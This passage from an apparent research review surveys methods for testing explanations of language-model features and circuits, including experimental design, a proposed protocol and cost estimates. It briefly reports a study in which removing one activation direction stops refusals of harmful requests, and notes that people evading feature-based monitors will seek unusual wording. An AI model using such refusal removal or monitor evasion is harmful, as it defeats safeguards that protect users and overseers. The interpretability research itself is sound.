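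These results don't show that the other 83 features are irrelevant. Some may have effects too small for the test to detect, and others may have backups that take over when they are removed. Guo, Li and Chen also note that tests based only on removing features do not measure the effects of other interventions, such as amplifying a feature.

### What a certificate leaves out

Asiaee's method reliably estimates a chosen score, but its main limit, as Asiaee states, is that it can't show that the score captures the mechanism of interest. In GPT-2 small, for example, He and colleagues found that the three heads that carried the answer were of a type that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Asiaee certified a different circuit of three heads, of a type that copies the remaining name into the answer, at a threshold of 0.90 after 110 tests. Both results can be right because they use different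 scores. One counts how often a swap at the last token changes the answer, and the other averages how much of the original preference returns, so neither certificate shows that its three heads are the only circuit for the task.

The choice of intervention can matter just as much. Asiaee estimated that the digit classifier with half its units removed had a fidelity of 0.99 when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

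How researchers score outputs also narrows the claim. Using at most 200 live tests per model, He et al. certified that removing a single direction from the internal activity of each of five models stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A response that opened without such a phrase but gave no useful help would therefore not count as a refusal.

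A certificate covers only the set of inputs that the tests drew from. The sentences about who received something came from 12 templates and 149 names, and the questions about capitals came from six templates and 67 countries. A circuit that passes on these could fail on a sentence with three people. Formal verification can cover more inputs for some small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves properties of circuits for every input in a continuous range, with experiments on standard image networks from verification research.

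## What the cases share, where they differ, and how their methods would test automated explanations

Chemists, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have all had several explanations that fit their data, and looked for an input on which the explanations' predictions differ. The cases differ mainly in which part of that work took the most resources.

| System studied | Source of the rivals | How a rival makes a prediction | Choice of inputs | Limit on the budget |
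|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions (Box and Hill) | Rate laws from chemistry | Formula | Highest bound on the expected fall in entropy | Laboratory runs |
| Light-sensitive protein (Pagnier and colleagues) | Three published models | Fitted equations | Light signal with the largest gap between predicted currents | Life of the cell |
| People judging digits (Golan and colleagues) | Nine trained networks | Network's output | Images synthesised to make two networks disagree | Participants' time |
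| Simulated learners (ATLAS) | Networks trained on the data so far | Network's output | Reward tables on which the networks disagree | Computing time |
| Brain regions for places (Antonello and colleagues) | GPT-4's summaries of phrases | Stories that fit the summary | Stories meant to excite one region and suppress its neighbours | Scanner time |
| "Reasoning" features (Ma and colleagues) | A definition of reasoning and Gemini's guess at a pattern | Gemini's reading of the words | Texts with the pattern or the reasoning, but not both | Language-model calls |
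| SAE features (Han and colleagues) | Four explanations from GPT-5 | GPT-5's reading of the words | Positive tests of one explanation at a time | Language-model calls |
| Attention heads (He and colleagues) | Every way the claim could be false | Probability of each result | Interventions that best exclude the nearest false case | Number of interventions |

In chemistry and neuroscience, predictions are easier to get than observations. A fitted model predicts the response to any input in a fraction of a second, but each observation uses up a laboratory run or part of a cell's life, and many have to be repeated because of noise. The reverse is true for an SAE feature, because one pass through the language model gives the exact activation, while getting a prediction from an explanation such as "physical or digital locks" requires a person or another model to apply it to a text.

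*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference with a cost estimate for image networks. Running the network gives a neuron's activation on every image in a dataset, but paying three people to judge whether one explanation applies to each image would cost about $600.

Competing explanations are also harder to find for a network's features. Box and Hill could take their rate laws from chemistry, but someone has to invent the alternatives to a feature's explanation. A language model that has seen only top-activating examples may just reword the same idea.

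The exact rule for choosing inputs also matters less when observations are easy to collect. In Guo's simulations with moderately wrong forecasts, the variance rule identified the true mechanism in 61.0% of tasks after one experiment, 94.1% after four and 96.7% after eight. The informed rules, including confirmation-first, performed more alike as the number of experiments grew. For a researcher who can run thousands of texts, careful selection mainly reduces the number of predictions needed.

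### The closest precedents

No published study seems to have used expected information gain (EIG) to choose test inputs for verbal explanations of a unit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent comes close, because it tests competing explanations on matched texts, but none of its seven measures shows how well a text would separate those explanations.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does use EIG to choose between rules stated in words, although the rules come from games. In one game, Zendo, a player tries to work out a hidden rule by building scenes from coloured blocks and learning whether each one obeys it. A language model proposes rules and possible scenes, and another translates the rules into code that predicts whether each scene will obey them. A program then picks the scene with the highest EIG. After seven scenes, the system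 had to classify eight new ones.

| Method of choosing scenes | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.72 |
| Random generator | 5.84 |
| EIG | 6.55 |

Guessing would score 4, so the scenes the language model chose on its own gave the system little information. The ranking mattered more than the source of the scenes. With ten candidates per round, the language model and a random generator both led to a score of 6.55. Random proposals would probably do worse for an SAE feature, because almost no random text separates two explanations of something rare.

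*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models struggle to gather information adaptively, though training with rewards for information gain helped. Until such training is common, it seems safer to let a language model propose the texts and have a program rank them.

### A protocol for testing explanations of a feature

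Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, so it is a proposal.

1. Gather about five explanations of the feature. Include the simplest one that mentions only words, such as "the word 'lock'", and add "none of these" to the list.
2. Measure how often the simulator misapplies an explanation, counting false alarms and misses separately.
3. Build a pool of about 200 texts from natural near-misses and generated minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in a single respect.
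4. Have a cheap simulator apply every explanation to every text, and rank the texts by EIG divided by the cost of using them.
5. Have a stronger simulator repeat the predictions for the top 20 texts, run these texts through the network, and update the probability of each explanation.
6. Stop when one explanation reaches a probability of 95% or when no remaining text would be informative. If "none of these" is ahead, write new explanations and test them on new texts.
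7. Check the surviving explanation on a fresh random sample.

#### The list of rivals

A word-level explanation is a useful rival because a program can apply it without mistakes. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) pair each hypothesis with a Python program that makes its predictions, and use a language model only when no program is adequate. A short program can check whether a text contains the word "lock", but a person or language model has to judge whether the text refers to "physical or digital locks".

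Each explanation also needs a prior probability. The Zendo system makes it inversely proportional to the number of words in the explanation, so a six-word explanation starts with half the weight of a three-word one. This mild preference for short explanations discourages a language model from adding an exception for every failed test.

Including "none of these" as an option prevents a poor explanation from winning just because the others are worse. If about half the texts in the pool activate the feature, "none of these" can give every text a 50% chance of activating it. An explanation then has to predict clearly better than a coin toss. The table shows the odds between an explanation and "none of these" after ten texts, starting from equal odds.

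| Correct predictions out of ten | Simulator wrong 10% of the time | Simulator wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 to 1 for the explanation | 19 to 1 for |
| 8 | 4 to 1 for | 6 to 1 for |
| 7 | 2 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for |
| 6 | 18 to 1 against | 1.4 to 1 against |

#### The simulator's error

With seven correct predictions, the conclusion depends on how reliable the simulator is. A researcher can measure its reliability on rules a program can check, such as "words ending in 'u'", by comparing the simulator's answers with the program's. Explanations that depend on meaning need human labels, which also contain mistakes. In the crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid raters were wrong 13% of the time even about clear concepts such as lizards.

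Asking a language model how sure it is may not be enough. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that neither model scored significantly better on a standard measure of accuracy than it would have by answering 50% every time.

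Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities. When they used it to choose experiments, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. It had also become better at ranking hypotheses, so calibration may not explain the whole gain.

Rescaling a model's probabilities improved calibration almost as much as training, but rescaling requires cases with known answers, which the program-checked rules would supply. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. A correction measured on simple rules might therefore also work for other explanations, though this would need testing.

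#### The pool of texts

Similar features are a good source of natural near-misses. McCann proposes finding the features whose activating texts overlap most with those of the feature under study, then collecting texts that activate either the original feature or a neighbour, but not both. If a neighbour fires on locks of hair, its texts will test whether the explanation "the word 'lock'" is too broad. The comparison also tests whether an explanation would fit the neighbours just as well. That is a common problem, since 82% of the expert-labelled features in McCann's data shared their label with at least one other.

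Minimal pairs can test distinctions that rarely occur in a corpus. The explanation determines what should stay the same within a pair. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), points out that a grammatical feature should still respond when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. Replacing "locks" with "keys" therefore tests the explanation "the word 'lock'" against "plural nouns".

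#### Ranking and updating

Activations take very little compute, so a researcher might as well run all 200 texts. The ranking is still useful because it shows which predictions are worth checking carefully. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly reduced the labeling work in the crowdsourcing study. They chose which images to show people by combining the neuron's activations with a lightweight image-and-text model's guesses about where a concept was present. This reduced the number of labels needed about 30-fold compared with choosing images uniformly at random.

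Dividing each text's EIG by its cost can change the ranking. A text with an EIG of 0.6 bits yields 6 bits per dollar if a person judges it for 10 cents. A text with an EIG of 0.2 bits yields 20 bits per dollar if a language model can judge it for 1 cent. The top 20 texts should also include several kinds, since a simulator that is wrong about one sentence on door locks will probably be wrong about the next.

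A program should also update the explanations' probabilities. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search for the feature that best represents a given concept. When the concept was clinical symptoms, the model GLM-5.2 designed sensible control texts but then chose a feature that fired strongly on a medical history containing no symptoms. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct explanation, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one. If the program keeps every explanation with its current probability, a good early one cannot get lost.

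#### The final sample

The last check needs care because most features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and the simulator has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 random texts, the simulator would wrongly predict about 100 activations and could correctly predict only one, so even a perfect explanation would look bad. A better method is to draw separate random samples from the texts that activate the feature, the texts that seem to match the explanation, and all other texts, and then weight each sample by its group's share of the corpus.

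The choice of score also matters, because only five of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues examined penalised both overly broad and overly narrow explanations in their sanity checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both match the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. For the imaginary neuron that responds to pets, it is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

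### What it would cost

Testing five explanations on 200 texts takes 1,000 predictions per feature, or 16 million for an SAE with 16,000 features. The estimate below uses the prices that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list for GPT-5.4 and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. It assumes that the model reads 150 tokens and writes one for each prediction.

| Work per feature | Model | Cost for 16,000 features |
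|---|---|---|
| Write explanations and texts (4,000 tokens read, 3,500 written) | GPT-5.4 | $2,880 |
| 1,000 first predictions | GPT-4o mini | $370 |
| 100 careful predictions for the top 20 texts | GPT-5.4 | $2,460 |
| 100 predictions for the final sample | GPT-5.4 | $2,460 |

The total is about $8,200, or 51 cents per feature. If GPT-5.4 also made all the first predictions, those alone would cost about $24,600. Extra rounds, written reasoning and human checks would raise the cost, while judging several texts in one call would lower it.

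The total of $8,200 is near the lower end of the range for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, $6,000 to $27,000. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured a cost of $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, or about $100 for 16,000 features. They project $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, or about $2,000 in total. This is probably too low, because the same projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost they measured. Scaled up to correct for this, the GPT-5.4 total would be about $6,500.

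### Which features are worth testing

The procedure makes most sense where a wrong explanation would change a decision, such as when a company wants to use a feature to monitor a model for harmful requests, or when a claim in a paper depends on what a feature means. Few people need carefully tested explanations for all 16,000 features. Testing 500 features of this kind at 51 cents each would cost about $255.

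Two simple checks can shorten the list further. If all the explanations agree on nearly every text in the first round of predictions, there is little to tell apart. Features that respond mainly to a single token also need little work, since one-shot explanations of the five such features in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison scored 89.5% on average.

Other features need a different kind of test. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by the words they make the model produce than by the text that activates them. To test explanations of these features, a researcher should change the feature's activity and watch the output. Features that respond weakly to many different tokens may have no short explanation. For these, the protocol would probably reject every candidate explanation, which is useful to know before relying on a label.

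### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose an explanation predicts that a text will activate a feature, but the feature does not activate. The explanation may be wrong, the simulator may have applied it incorrectly, or the text may lack what its writer meant to include. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

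Probabilities help to divide the blame. Suppose an explanation has an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, the prediction still fails 10% of the time because the simulator misreads the explanation, and if it is wrong, the prediction fails half the time. After one failure, the probability that the explanation is right is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

If a careful reader then confirms that the explanation predicts activation on this text, the chance of a misreading might fall from 10% to 1%. The same calculation now gives 7%. The second reading takes little effort and needs no new experiment, so it should come before anyone discards a favoured explanation.

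Noise and fatigue can silence a living neuron, but they can't explain why a feature fails to respond. However, a feature may have more than one function, contrary to a common assumption. If a feature responds to both software locks and locks of hair, the explanation "locks in software" is partly correct but will miss the activations on hair. A miss therefore refutes only the claim that the explanation is complete. If the feature doesn't respond to a software lock, the explanation has produced a false alarm, which is more serious because a second function can't account for it. Recording misses and false alarms separately preserves this distinction.

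An explainer can also easily find two functions where there is only one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent concluded that a feature in Gemma 2 2B has several meanings, because "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both scored well, with perfect results on detection. However, the texts that should activate the feature under the medical explanation did not activate it significantly more than the control texts did (p = 0.064), so the second meaning is doubtful. Even if the feature did respond to both, it might have a single broader function, such as detecting technical writing. The rival explanations should therefore include both "technical writing" and "code or medical research", and texts about law or engineering would help to distinguish them.

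### Strong inference and positive tests

In 1964, the biophysicist John Platt published an article in *Science* recommending a method he called strong inference. The scientist thinks of several hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats this with the hypotheses that remain. Platt argued that fields such as molecular biology advanced unusually fast because researchers there did this systematically. The protocol for features follows the same steps, but each result changes the probabilities of the explanations instead of excluding any, because a simulator's predictions are rarely clean enough for one result to rule an explanation out.

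In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended people's simpler habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where they expect it to hold. Earlier psychologists had treated this habit as a bias. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried examples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so examples like these could never prove their guess wrong.

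Klayman and Ha pointed out that positive tests fail here because the guess is narrower than the rule. When the rule applies to few cases and the guess is about equally broad, positive tests are much more likely to reveal a mistake than negative ones. Many SAE features fit this description. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and an explanation covers the same number of texts, 80% of which activate the feature. A random text that fits the explanation will expose the mistake 20% of the time, compared with about once in 50,000 tries for a random text that doesn't fit.

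This is a good argument for beginning with positive tests. Klayman and Ha also considered starting from cases known to have the property, which can catch a guess that is too narrow. For a feature, this means checking whether the explanation covers texts that activate it. In the example, that check would also expose the mistake 20% of the time. The texts should come from the whole activation range, since the strongest examples may all fit the narrow explanation.

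The EIG calculation can combine the two approaches if "none of these" is on the list of explanations. Suppose "none of these" has a probability of 20%, two explanations have 40% each, and the simulator is wrong 10% of the time. A text on which both explanations predict activation has an EIG of 0.10 bits, because a unit that stayed inactive would count against both. A text on which they disagree has an EIG of 0.42 bits. Without "none of these", the first text would have an EIG of zero and the program would never choose it.

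### Are discriminating inputs representative?

The final random sample measures an explanation's accuracy on the text the model normally reads. Scores on close negatives do not, and neither do scores on sentences written to separate two explanations, which may be unlike anything in that text. A researcher can include the earlier tests in the accuracy estimate by reweighting them, as Asiaee does for interventions, if they were drawn from the corpus with known probabilities. Sentences written by a language model were not drawn this way, so they can help to choose an explanation but should not count towards its accuracy.

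The corpus also shows how much a distinction matters. If two explanations disagree about one text in a million, and the feature fires on one in 10,000, the choice between them affects about 1% of the feature's activations. The shorter explanation would be enough for someone browsing labels, but that 1% could be important to someone using the feature to detect harmful requests, because people who want to avoid detection will look for unusual wording.

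Unusual sentences can also produce unusual behaviour, so a test result might reflect a quirk of the sentence instead of a difference between the explanations. Natural near-misses from the corpus are therefore preferable, and where there are none, several generated sentences on different subjects are safer than one. If a feature doesn't activate on a generated sentence about a door lock but does activate on door locks in ordinary text, the ordinary text is better evidence for choosing the label.
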